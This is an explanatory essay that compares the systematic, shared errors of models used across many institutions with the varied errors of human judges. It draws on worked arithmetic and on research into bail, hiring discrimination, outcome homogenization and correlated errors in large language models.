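# Is systematic model error worse than random human error?

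## What exactly is being compared?

Employers, lenders, hospitals, benefits offices and courts all sort people, deciding, for example, which applicants get an interview and which scans go to a specialist. Until recently humans did nearly all of this sorting, and they made mistakes. Models, which are programs that have learned from past cases how to score new ones, now do a growing share of it, and many institutions get their models from the same few suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this situation, where many deciders rely on one algorithm or on closely related ones. In a polyculture, different institutions use different models or different people.

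Replacing human judges with a model that makes fewer mistakes can still increase the number of people who get a wrong answer at every institution they go to. People who judge cases separately tend to make different mistakes, while a single model repeats its own, so someone it misjudges at one institution is misjudged at the next one too. Whether this makes the switch morally worse than it would be if only the total number of errors mattered is open to argument, but some arithmetic helps to clarify the trade-off.

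### A worked case

In a simplified example, 10,000 people each apply to three institutions and all of them should be accepted, so every refusal is an error.

In the human case, each institution has its own judges, who err on 10% of cases. Their errors are independent, so a mistake at the first institution doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the second. Each institution wrongly refuses 1,000 people, which gives 3,000 failures in all. The chance of getting through all three without an error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so 7,290 people suffer no error and 2,710 suffer at least one. The chance of an error at all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so 10 people are wrongly refused every time.

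Now all three institutions switch to one model, which errs on 6% of cases. It wrongly refuses 400 people in a subgroup of 500 (80%) and 200 of the remaining 9,500 (about 2.1%). The model always gives the same answer for the same file, and the three institutions give it the same files, so all three wrongly refuse the same 600 people.

| | Independent human judges | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
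| Failures in total | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| People with at least one failure | 2,710 | 600 |
| People with exactly one | 2,430 | 0 |
| People with exactly two | 270 | 0 |
| People with three | 10 | 600 |

Total failures drop by two fifths, and the number of people who suffer any failure drops by more than three quarters, but the number who fail everywhere rises sixtyfold.

Two things change at once here, because the model is both more accurate and shared. To separate their effects, imagine that the institutions run three different models, each wrong about 6% of people and independent of the others. Total failures are again 1,800, but they now affect about 1,694 people, and only about two people fail everywhere (0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06 × 10,000). So greater accuracy explains the fall in the total, and sharing explains why 600 people fail everywhere instead of about two. *Picking on the Same Person*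 (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls it a systemic failure when one person gets the bad outcome from every decider they face. The baseline of independence is the rate of systemic failure to expect if the deciders' errors were unrelated, which here is about two people in ten thousand. Outcome homogenization is an excess over that baseline, and the paper measures it as a ratio.

Both columns of the table are idealized. As the 2022 paper points out, hiring managers with similar needs or similar prejudices will often turn down the same people, so a real figure for human judges would probably exceed 10. Vendors may customize a model for each client, and clients may combine its output with other information, which would lower the 600. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that firms regularly experiment with the algorithms they use, and that algorithms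 can be non-deterministic. The case also leaves out scarcity, because each institution can accept everyone who qualifies, like a benefits office but unlike an employer with one vacancy.

### Systematic, noisy, independent, correlated

The terms "systematic error" and "random error" come from metrology, the science of measurement. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or changes predictably when the measurement is repeated. Random error is the part that changes unpredictably. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has a systematic error, and its owner can correct for it once they know about it. The error is systematic even if its cause is unknown.

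Judgments about people work in roughly the same way. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes bias as the average error across many judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. His co-author Olivier Sibony gives the example of several people guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. Nearly all of them guess too low, which is bias, and no two guesses match, which is noise. Sibony specifies that noise is "unwanted" variability, because variety is sometimes welcome. It is unwelcome when two doctors read the same case and reach different diagnoses, since at least one of them must be wrong. Noise also occurs within one person, as when a judge passes a harsher sentence on a hot day.

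Sibony says that replacing the judges with an algorithm removes the noise but may introduce a systematic bias. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the book's third author, expresses the same hope and reservation in the subtitle of *Governing by Algorithm*, "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias", and concedes in the paper that algorithms can encode or perpetuate discrimination (Sunstein, 2022).

Systematic error is broader than bias in Kahneman's sense, which is average error. An error is systematic if it recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up. A scoring tool that overrates every applicant from one town by ten points, and underrates every applicant from an equally large town by ten, has an average error of zero, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict its error for each of them.

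Independence and correlation describe how the errors of different deciders relate. Errors are independent if knowing that one decider got a case wrong doesn't help predict whether another did. They are correlated if they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Three deterministic models with unrelated blind spots each repeat their mistakes, yet their errors are independent. No single model is noisy, but the group is, because its members can give the same person different answers. Three judges whose decisions vary with their moods, and who all read the same misleading reference letter, are noisy and have correlated errors. The familiar contrast between systematic model error and random human error therefore mixes two questions, whether a decider would make the same mistake again and whether the next decider would make it too.

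Averaging tends to cancel independent errors. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) traces this observation to the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. It also cites Afrin and Shihab's finding that averaging the scores of a panel of model judges keeps any error the judges share, and that the scores alone do not reveal this error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies the idea to forecasting. If many people consult the same three to five language models before deciding, the crowd's effective diversity shrinks from the number of people to the number of models.

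In the worked case, though, applicants go from one judge to the next and nobody averages the judgments, so all 3,000 human errors affect someone. Because the judges err independently, a person wrongly refused by the first has a 90% chance of a correct answer from the second, while a person wrongly refused by the shared model gets the same wrong answer every time.

### Four things "correlated" can mean

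Writers on this subject use "correlated errors" for at least four patterns, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

In the worked case, different deciders make correlated errors about the same person. This can happen simply because they use the same model. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for many employers through online games, and found that 42 of its models were used by more than one company. An applicant refused by such a model at one company was certain to be refused at any other company that used it. A pending lawsuit alleges a similar pattern on a larger scale. The plaintiff claims that a single vendor's screening software blocked applications to more than 100 jobs before any employer considered them (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). The claim is unproven, and the number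 of refusals alone would not establish correlation. If employers independently turned down 97 of every 100 applicants, about one in twenty people who applied to 100 jobs would still be refused every time.

Errors can also correlate within a group. Face Equality International, which campaigns for people with facial differences, asked them about the face checks in banking and similar secure apps. Of those who answered, 14% said the checks never worked for them, and only 21% said they worked every time. These figures are self-reports, not measured failure rates, but they illustrate how failures can be concentrated among people who share a trait, even if they use different banks.

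Group correlation and person-level correlation can produce different numbers of systemic failures even when the total number of failures is the same. Suppose that three human judges share a prejudice, so that each wrongly refuses 80% of the subgroup and 2.1% of everybody else, but that they decide independently within each group. The total is again 1,800 failures. The systemic failures are the 51.2% of the subgroup (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 256 people, whom all three judges refuse, and hardly anyone outside it. If the three deciders were identical, there would be 600 systemic failures, including 200 people outside the subgroup with no known trait in common.

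A third pattern is repetition over time. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so one poor session could count against an applicant for most of a year. A person who reapplies to a human reader may get a different reader, or the same one in a better mood. How long a model's error lasts depends on the model's inputs. Hedden and Raghavan observe that the same candidates would come last every year only if the ranking rested on features that never change, and they think any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent job performance.

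The word can also describe one fault that strikes many people at once. The term monoculture comes from farming, where a single blight can destroy a whole crop. If the shared model treats everybody correctly in normal times but has a 6% chance of a corrupted update that makes it refuse all 10,000 people at all three institutions, the expected number of failures is still 1,800. Each person's risk of failing everywhere is 6%, and no subgroup bears more than its share. But the possible outcomes are now no failures or 30,000 of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* mentions a financial example, in which institutions that use the same risk models look diversified until they all fail together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that convergence on one algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even without a shock, and even if that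 algorithm is the more accurate choice for each decider alone.

### From statistical victims to identified ones

The two columns of the table also differ in how much anyone could know beforehand about who will suffer.

With independent human judges, about 10 people will fail everywhere, but nobody can identify them in advance, so they are statistical victims. If the result depends on the order of the files or the temperature of the room, there may not even be a fact about who they will be until the judges decide.

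The subgroup is further along the scale. If the developer tests the model before release and finds the 80% error rate, it can predict that about 400 of these 500 people will be wrongly refused by every institution, but not which 400. All 500 belong to a foreseeable subgroup, meaning people with a describable trait for whom a high failure rate can be predicted before anyone uses the system.

The identified victim is at the far end of the scale, a particular person already known to be the one at high risk, even if nobody knows their name. A deterministic model makes identification unusually easy, because anybody with access to the model and the files can run one on the other and see the refusals before they take effect. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues did something close to this after the fact, when they computed the results that applicants would have received from pymetrics models for jobs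 they never applied to. But picking out the mistaken refusals also requires some knowledge of the right answer. An institution may therefore have victims it could identify with modest effort but has not, and they fall somewhere between the subgroup and the identified individual. Philosophers disagree about whether a victim's place on this scale matters morally.

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says that people can recognize bias in a single decision, such as an employer turning a woman down because she is a woman, whereas noise shows up only in the statistics of many judgments. This seems only partly true of a model. Its 80% error rate may well have a cause that an investigator could find, but a single refusal letter doesn't reveal it, and the person who receives the letter is no better able to recognize the error than someone whose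 judge was having a bad day.

### Prospects and outcomes

Philosophers and economists distinguish between judging a risky policy ex ante, by the prospects people face before the outcome, and ex post, by what happens to them.

The table gives the ex post comparison. Human error leaves 2,710 people with at least one failure, 10 of whom have three, while the model leaves 600 people with three failures each and nobody else with any. The ex ante comparison depends on what one knows. If nobody knows who belongs to the subgroup, switching to the model lowers everyone's expected number of failures from 0.3 to 0.18 and their chance of any failure from 27.1% to 6%, but raises their chance of three failures from 0.1% to 6%. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding any refusal would welcome the switch, but someone who needs only one yes out of three would not.

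These prospects differ once we know who is in the subgroup. Its members now expect 2.4 failures each, up from 0.3. The other 9,500 expect fewer failures than before, about 0.06 each, but their chance of failing everywhere rises from 0.1% to 2.1%.

Given the model and the files, each person's chance of a systemic failure is either 0 or 1. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar objection to monoculture, that a shared algorithm gives each job candidate a chance of 0 or 1, while a polyculture gives most candidates a chance in between. They reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that a set of different deterministic algorithms also gives each candidate a chance of 0 or 1 once the order in which the firms hire is fixed.

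### When a refusal is not a mistake

In the worked case, everyone deserves a yes by assumption. Real institutions can't be sure of that, and some work in fields where people disagree about what the right answer is.

Errors are easier to identify in diagnosis, where a later test can often establish whether a tumour was present. Lending and bail are harder. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but never whether those it refused would have, and a court never learns how the defendants it kept in jail would have behaved if released. In hiring, people disagree about the standard itself. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues note that merit is far more subjective than whether a photograph contains a dog, and that some people deserve rejection from every post they seek, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Their formal definition of failure allows for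 this by counting wrong classifications where a true answer exists and letting a rejection count as a failure where none does.

The pymetrics data are of the latter kind. On average, the company's models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. Each model had learned to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in the company's database, so a recommendation meant, roughly, that an applicant played like the people already in the job. The study did not examine whether playing like them predicts doing the job well. It counted the people whom the models rejected for every position they applied to. This is a measure of exclusion, and it may include people whom a perfectly accurate judge would also have rejected for those positions.

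## Are human mistakes random and independent?

In the worked case, the three human judges made independent errors, so only 10 of the 10,000 people were wrongly refused by all three. The more real judges repeat one another's errors, the further they would exceed that figure.

### Three parts of an error

Suppose a candidate who deserves 70 points in an interview gets 58. All the interviewers mark people with this candidate's background down by five points. This interviewer takes off another four because of a dislike of career gaps, and three more because it is late on a Friday. *Decision System Engineering* divides an evaluator's error in the same way, into a bias that all evaluators share, a lasting bias that varies between evaluators, and "occasion noise", which changes with each judgment.

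Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the error that judges share bias and the rest noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains that level noise means some judges are harsher than others on average, and pattern noise means judges respond differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, such as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

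| Part of the error | Would the same judge repeat it? | Would the next judge repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common bias | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting differences between judges | Yes | Only by coincidence, or if the two are alike |
| Occasion noise | No | Usually not |

Only occasion noise is random in the everyday sense. The interviewer's dislike of career gaps is noise to an employer with many interviewers, but it is also a systematic error, because this interviewer will repeat it with every candidate who has a gap.

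Kahneman told Behavioral Scientist that bias and noise are equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy. Mean squared error, the usual measure, is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Human judges with a bias of 6 points and noise of 8 therefore have a mean squared error of 36 + 64 = 100, the same as a noiseless model with a bias of 10. But someone who can ask for a second opinion may prefer the humans, since only the 6 points of bias are sure to recur in a second human's judgment, whereas the model would repeat all 10.

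Occasion noise can be large even among experts. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy sample at two different times correlated at only 0.61. In another study it cites, experts' repeated estimates of the time needed for the same software task differed by 71%. Still, a person's second guess usually improves on the first by less than another person's guess would. *Decision System Engineering* attributes this pattern to the bias that stays with each person.

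### What another judge is worth

Suppose that *n* judges score a case, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is nσ² for the judges taken singly plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0, the variance of the judges' average is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as more judges are added. If ρ is 0.3, the variance can never fall below 0.3σ². The table gives the variance as a share of one judge's, and the last column gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as the correlated ones.

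| Judges | Variance at ρ = 0 | Variance at ρ = 0.3 | Independent equivalent at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

Going from 10 judges to 100 removes nine tenths of the remaining variance if their errors are independent, but only about a sixth if the errors correlate at 0.3. *Decision System Engineering* works out a more extreme case, a panel of twelve whose lasting biases correlate at 0.9. The panel reduces bias about as well as 1.1 independent members would, while its occasion noise falls to 0.29 of a single member's. Its average score is therefore much steadier than a single member's but not much less biased, and outsiders could easily mistake the steadiness for accuracy.

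Correlation also matters when a person applies to one institution after another. In the worked case, each judge errs on 10% of people. If these errors correlate at 0.3, someone wrongly refused by the first judge has a 37% chance of being wrongly refused by the second (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), up from 10%. The number wrongly refused by all three depends on more than the correlation between pairs. If people's individual risks of a wrong refusal follow a beta distribution, a common choice for data of this kind, about 190 people are wrongly refused by all three. That is far more than the 10 expected if errors were independent, but less than a third of the 600 whom the shared model refused everywhere.

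### How much judges disagree

Bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, suggest that human judges can be individually predictable yet differ from one another. Magistrates there decide whether a defendant can leave on a personal bond, with nothing to pay in advance, or must put up money first. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,361 such decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's rulings. For 17 of the 21, a small tree reproduced at least 85% of the rulings the researchers kept for the analysis, so most of these magistrates were quite predictable. But the magistrates differed in which factors mattered to them. The defendant's age mattered to all of them, for example, while race mattered only to some.

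The researchers then matched a case with a similar one decided by the same magistrate and a similar one decided by a second magistrate, and repeated this about 1,000 times for each pairing. A magistrate ruled the same way on both of their own cases about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

Both percentages are hard to interpret on their own. Before these tests, Manchanda and colleagues removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could predict. They read 100 of the removed cases and traced every one to a form error, a record from another county or a detail missing from the database. Excluding them is fair, but removing a magistrate's least predictable rulings also makes the magistrate look more consistent. On the other hand, some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between defendants whose cases are similar but not identical.

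The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, and two magistrates who each refused that share at random would agree 71% of the time. The researchers describe 55% as close to random guessing, which would be true if the two outcomes were equally common. Agreement as low as 55% suggests that refusal rates differ widely between magistrates, or that the sampled cases had a different mix of outcomes. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number because both come from the same sets of cases, and it points to lasting differences between magistrates.

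For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for two of the magistrates predicted opposite decisions in 94% of cases. The comparison relies on predictions because the two magistrates never ruled on the same case. If the predictions are accurate and each case has a right answer, the pair's errors are closer to opposite than to independent, because one magistrate would nearly always release a young defendant whom the other would wrongly hold.

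*Decision System Engineering* describes how the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested reviewer disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separately staffed committees. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5% and 50.6%). The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59. Good papers tend to impress everyone, so this correlation reflects shared recognition of quality as well as shared error.

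New York City assigns bail defendants to judges effectively at random, yet *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. The paper also cites evidence of occasion noise. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team suffered an upset loss, and a ten-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7% less likely to rule for the applicant. Even this noise may not be independent across judges, because a hot day affects every courtroom in a city at once. Switching judges that afternoon wouldn't avoid the effect, though returning a week later might.

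### Mistakes that many judges make

Judges who disagree this much can still have errors in common. The best-known evidence is a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, and the researchers trained a model to predict that risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on human and machine judging, reports that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest.

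Judges tended to treat high-risk people as low-risk if the current charge was minor, and low-risk people as high-risk if it was serious. Sunstein, in Oxford Law Blogs' *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), calls this "Current Offense Bias" and says it holds for the whole population of judges, not only the strictest. If so, low-risk people facing serious charges are a subgroup that judges will foreseeably misjudge, like the 500 people whom the model misjudged in the worked case. Getting a different judge would then help these defendants less than it would if judges' errors were independent.

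The same study also contains evidence of noise. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions, rather than to predict defendants' behaviour, did better than the judges at reducing crime, which the study measured mainly by missed court dates. The model copied the judges' usual tendencies but not their changes of mood, so inconsistency must have caused part of their error. In simulations, following the risk model's recommendations cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

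Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of many judges, which makes it hard to tell a mistake from a difference in values or information. A judge who jails someone with a low predicted risk may have noticed something in court that isn't in the data. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) therefore tests New York judges one at a time. The test allows each judge to weigh the harms of jailing and release differently, even depending on the defendant's race, and to have private information. It then looks for decisions that neither can explain, such as releasing one type of defendant while jailing another that must be less likely to miss court.

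For at least 20% of the judges, no combination of values and private information within these limits could explain their decisions. These judges reacted too weakly to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. The 20% is a lower bound, so Sunstein may still be right about the whole population, but Rambachan's result doesn't show that every judge makes the mistake. It also doesn't support replacing judges altogether. In Rambachan's estimates, automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where these judges made their mistakes, did at least as well as leaving every decision to them. Automating every decision lowered worst-case social welfare by up to 25% under some ways of weighing missed court dates against detention.

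Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues in which a minority of judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. A different judge may therefore be more skilful. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite research from 1975 in which bail judges relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that recommendation is wrong, changing the judge may make no difference.

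### Shared prejudice in hiring

Employers can share a prejudice and still differ greatly in its strength. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They applied to up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Because they assigned the names at random, a consistent difference in replies shows how employers respond to the names.

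Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The data are consistent with all 108 companies favouring white names at least slightly, but the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, and expected at most about one of them to be wrongly identified.

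Even when an applicant needs only one yes, a small bias shared by employers adds up over many applications. If employers contact roughly 23% of applicants with Black names and 25% of those with white names, and otherwise decide independently, a person who sends ten applications would hear from nobody 7.3% of the time with a Black name and 5.6% of the time with a white one. The two-point gap at each employer raises the risk of hearing from nobody by almost a third. This effect is still much smaller than that of the shared model in the worked case, which wrongly refused 80% of its subgroup everywhere.

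Men and women heard back equally often on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, because some favoured men and others women. An applicant who lost out at one company because of their sex might have an advantage at the next, but no comparable group of employers favoured Black applicants. Applicants whose graduation dates implied they were over 40 also heard back less often, by 0.6 points on average. Employers may also share prejudices about accent and appearance, but an experiment with written applications cannot measure their effect.

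Because racial bias is concentrated in a few companies, applicants can look for work elsewhere, though this is harder for people tied to one trade. Industry explained about half of the variation between companies, and discrimination was especially common in car sales and services and in some kinds of retail. Screening software probably didn't cause the differences between companies, since racial gaps varied little across the outside platforms that ran the companies' hiring websites. Companies whose contact with applicants was more centralized had much smaller racial gaps. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that leaving hiring to many scattered managers doesn't by itself protect against bias.

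### The luck of the draw

Much human error, then, is systematic, and some of it affects the same people wherever they go. The main remaining difference from a shared model is that judges disagree with each other. A judge's quirks may be as persistent as a model's, but they usually affect only that judge's decisions, while a model's quirks affect decisions at every institution that uses it.

The benefit of this to a person depends on how many judges they will meet. A job applicant rejected because one interviewer dislikes career gaps has a real second chance with the next employer. An applicant with a distinctively Black name also gains from trying again, but faces part of the same disadvantage with each new application.

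A bail defendant usually gets one magistrate at the first hearing. Higher courts can correct a ruling, but Manchanda and colleagues note that they typically defer to the original judge. Because magistrates vary, the outcome for this defendant depends partly on luck. Ludwig and Mullainathan quote a judge who found it repugnant that a punishment should depend on the "purely fortuitous circumstance" of who hears the case. Before the hearing, a defendant has some chance of release if one magistrate on duty is lenient and the other is harsh. If the harsh one takes the case, the lenient one is no practical help. Hedden and Raghavan observe that many theorists think chances matter for fairness, while on a rival view only what finally happens to people counts. On that view, a defendant who gets the harsh magistrate gained nothing from the earlier chance of getting the lenient one.

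## Do models built from shared parts fail the same people?

Many institutions use separate models that developers trained on the same data or adapted from the same larger model. This arrangement falls between using independent human judges and using one shared model. Tests usually find that such models fail on the same cases more often than expected by chance. However, how much the models share is a poor predictor of how much their failures overlap, and the failures of models from rival companies also overlap considerably.

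### Measuring failure everywhere

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues measure the overlap with a ratio, the observed rate of systemic failure divided by the baseline of independence. The baseline is the product of the deciders' separate failure rates *f*:

H = (share of people failed by all *k* deciders) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

H is 0 when nobody fails everywhere, and 1 when as many people do as would if failures were independent. Anything above 1 is outcome homogenization. For the shared model in the worked case, H is 0.06 / 0.06³, or about 278. The other sets of three deciders discussed so far have a lower H.

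| Three deciders | Failure rate of each | People failed by all, of 10,000 | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human judges | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Human judges whose errors correlate at 0.3 | 10% | about 190 | 19 |
| Human judges with one shared prejudice | 6% | 256 | 119 |
| One shared model | 6% | 600 | 278 |

Dividing by the expected rate keeps a set of deciders from scoring badly just because each makes many mistakes. But it also means that a few people can produce a huge ratio when errors are rare, which makes H an awkward measure.

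Researchers often can't link one person's results across institutions, because of privacy rules or because the institutions serve different people. The group version of the ratio needs only each group's failure rate at each decider. It multiplies these rates within each group, takes a weighted average over the groups, and divides by the same expected rate as before:

H_group = Σ w_g (f₁,g × f₂,g × … × f_k,g) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

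Here w_g is the weight of group g. Uniform weights count every group equally, and worst-group weights count only the group with the highest rate of systemic failure. In the worked case, the product of the three failure rates is 0.512 for the subgroup and almost zero for everyone else, so H_group is about 1,185 with uniform weights and 2,370 with worst-group weights.

"Average" weights are meant to reflect how common each group is, but the formula multiplies together the group's shares of each decider's cases, then rescales the results. A group that makes up 5% of each institution's applicants gets a weight of about 0.015%, which lowers H_group to 0.39. Weighting the groups by their share of the population would give an H_group of 119.

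The group ratio can't detect overlap within a group. Suppose there are two groups of two people, and each of two models fails one person in each group. If both models fail the same person in each group, half of the people are failed by both, and the individual ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. If they fail different people, no one is failed by both, and the individual ratio is 0. The group ratio is 1 in both cases.

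### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems which share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will produce more systemic failures. They first tested it on systems that share training data. Their three datasets, all common in fairness research, covered 1,000 German credit contracts, 3.6 million people in a US census survey, and American law students.

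The researchers used the census data to train three models, which predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty threshold, and whether they had health insurance. They trained all three models on data from the same people in one version of the experiment, and each on a different random sample of the same population in the other. They tried four types of model and averaged the results of 25 runs for each size of training set.

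On all three datasets, models trained on the same people generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so comparing accuracy would have missed the difference. In some cases separate samples gave a ratio as high or higher, and the gap closed as the training sets grew, because two large samples of one population are much alike. This was a demanding test, because even the "separate" models learned about the same population from the same survey, while two lenders that each collected their own records would share less.

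In the census data, the overlap was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios stayed near 1. The models were repeatedly wrong about the same people, and an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed this pattern.

The second test concerned foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers trained one model to recognize earrings and another to recognize necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They either trained both from scratch or adapted both from CLIP, a foundation model for images. One way of adapting CLIP, called probing, leaves it unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its output. Another, called fine-tuning, adjusts all of CLIP's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If sharing causes the overlap, probing should give the highest ratio and training from scratch the lowest.

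Training from scratch gave the highest ratio, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the probed and fine-tuned models from doing so. If so, building models on a shared foundation model can lead to less overlap in their failures than training them from scratch on the same small dataset.

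Tests with RoBERTa, a foundation model for text, fitted the hypothesis better. Probing again gave more overlap than fine-tuning. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, gave about as much overlap as fine-tuning, which changes all of them. The text experiments could only compare groups, because the four tasks used unrelated texts and no individual appeared in all of them. Overall, the tests support the hypothesis for training data, but the number of parameters two models share doesn't predict how much their failures will overlap.

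### Services from different companies

The researchers in these experiments built their own models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) instead examined services that companies sold between 2020 and 2022. It drew on an existing audit of services that recognize emotions in faces, recognize spoken commands, or judge whether a text is positive or negative. For each task, the audit tested three competing services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, using eleven datasets in total.

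On every dataset, all three services failed together and succeeded together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The ratios below are approximate because the published failure rates are rounded.

| Task and dataset | Failure rates of the three services | All fail, expected | All fail, observed | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
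| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Sentiment (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 200 |

When the best of the three services got something wrong, there was often a roughly even chance that both competitors got it wrong too. Toups and colleagues could not tell whether shared parts were the cause, because the companies disclose little about how they build their products.

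The audit repeated its tests each year, so Toups and colleagues could see where services improved. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service got better at judging sentiment on a dataset called WAIMAI. Both competitors had also misjudged 36.7% of the texts it got wrong in 2020, but these texts made up only 11.6% of its corrections. It fixed 78 of them and newly failed on 78 others that both competitors also got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not change. Across all the improvements in the audit, cases that both competitors failed made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

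Part of this pattern is to be expected, because a mistake that two competing services avoid is probably easy for the third to fix, while a text that all three get wrong may be ambiguous or mislabeled. Still, a person whom every service fails gains less from progress than the rise in average accuracy suggests.

### Large language models

Institutions now use large language models for many tasks that once required a purpose-built system. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how far these models' errors overlap. They took several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer.

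On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as the component-sharing hypothesis predicts, but on Helm being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

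Better models make more similar mistakes. One possible reason, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge their measure can't rule out, is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models are more likely to choose them. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect. Either way, institutions that each buy the most accurate model available may end up with more similar models than institutions that choose less carefully.

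Later studies also found a large overlap between the errors of different companies' models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. By the formula for averaging correlated judges, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

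*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models estimating unknown quantities. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families. The shared part that matters most may therefore be something nearly all language models have in common, such as overlapping training text, although none of these studies isolates its effect.

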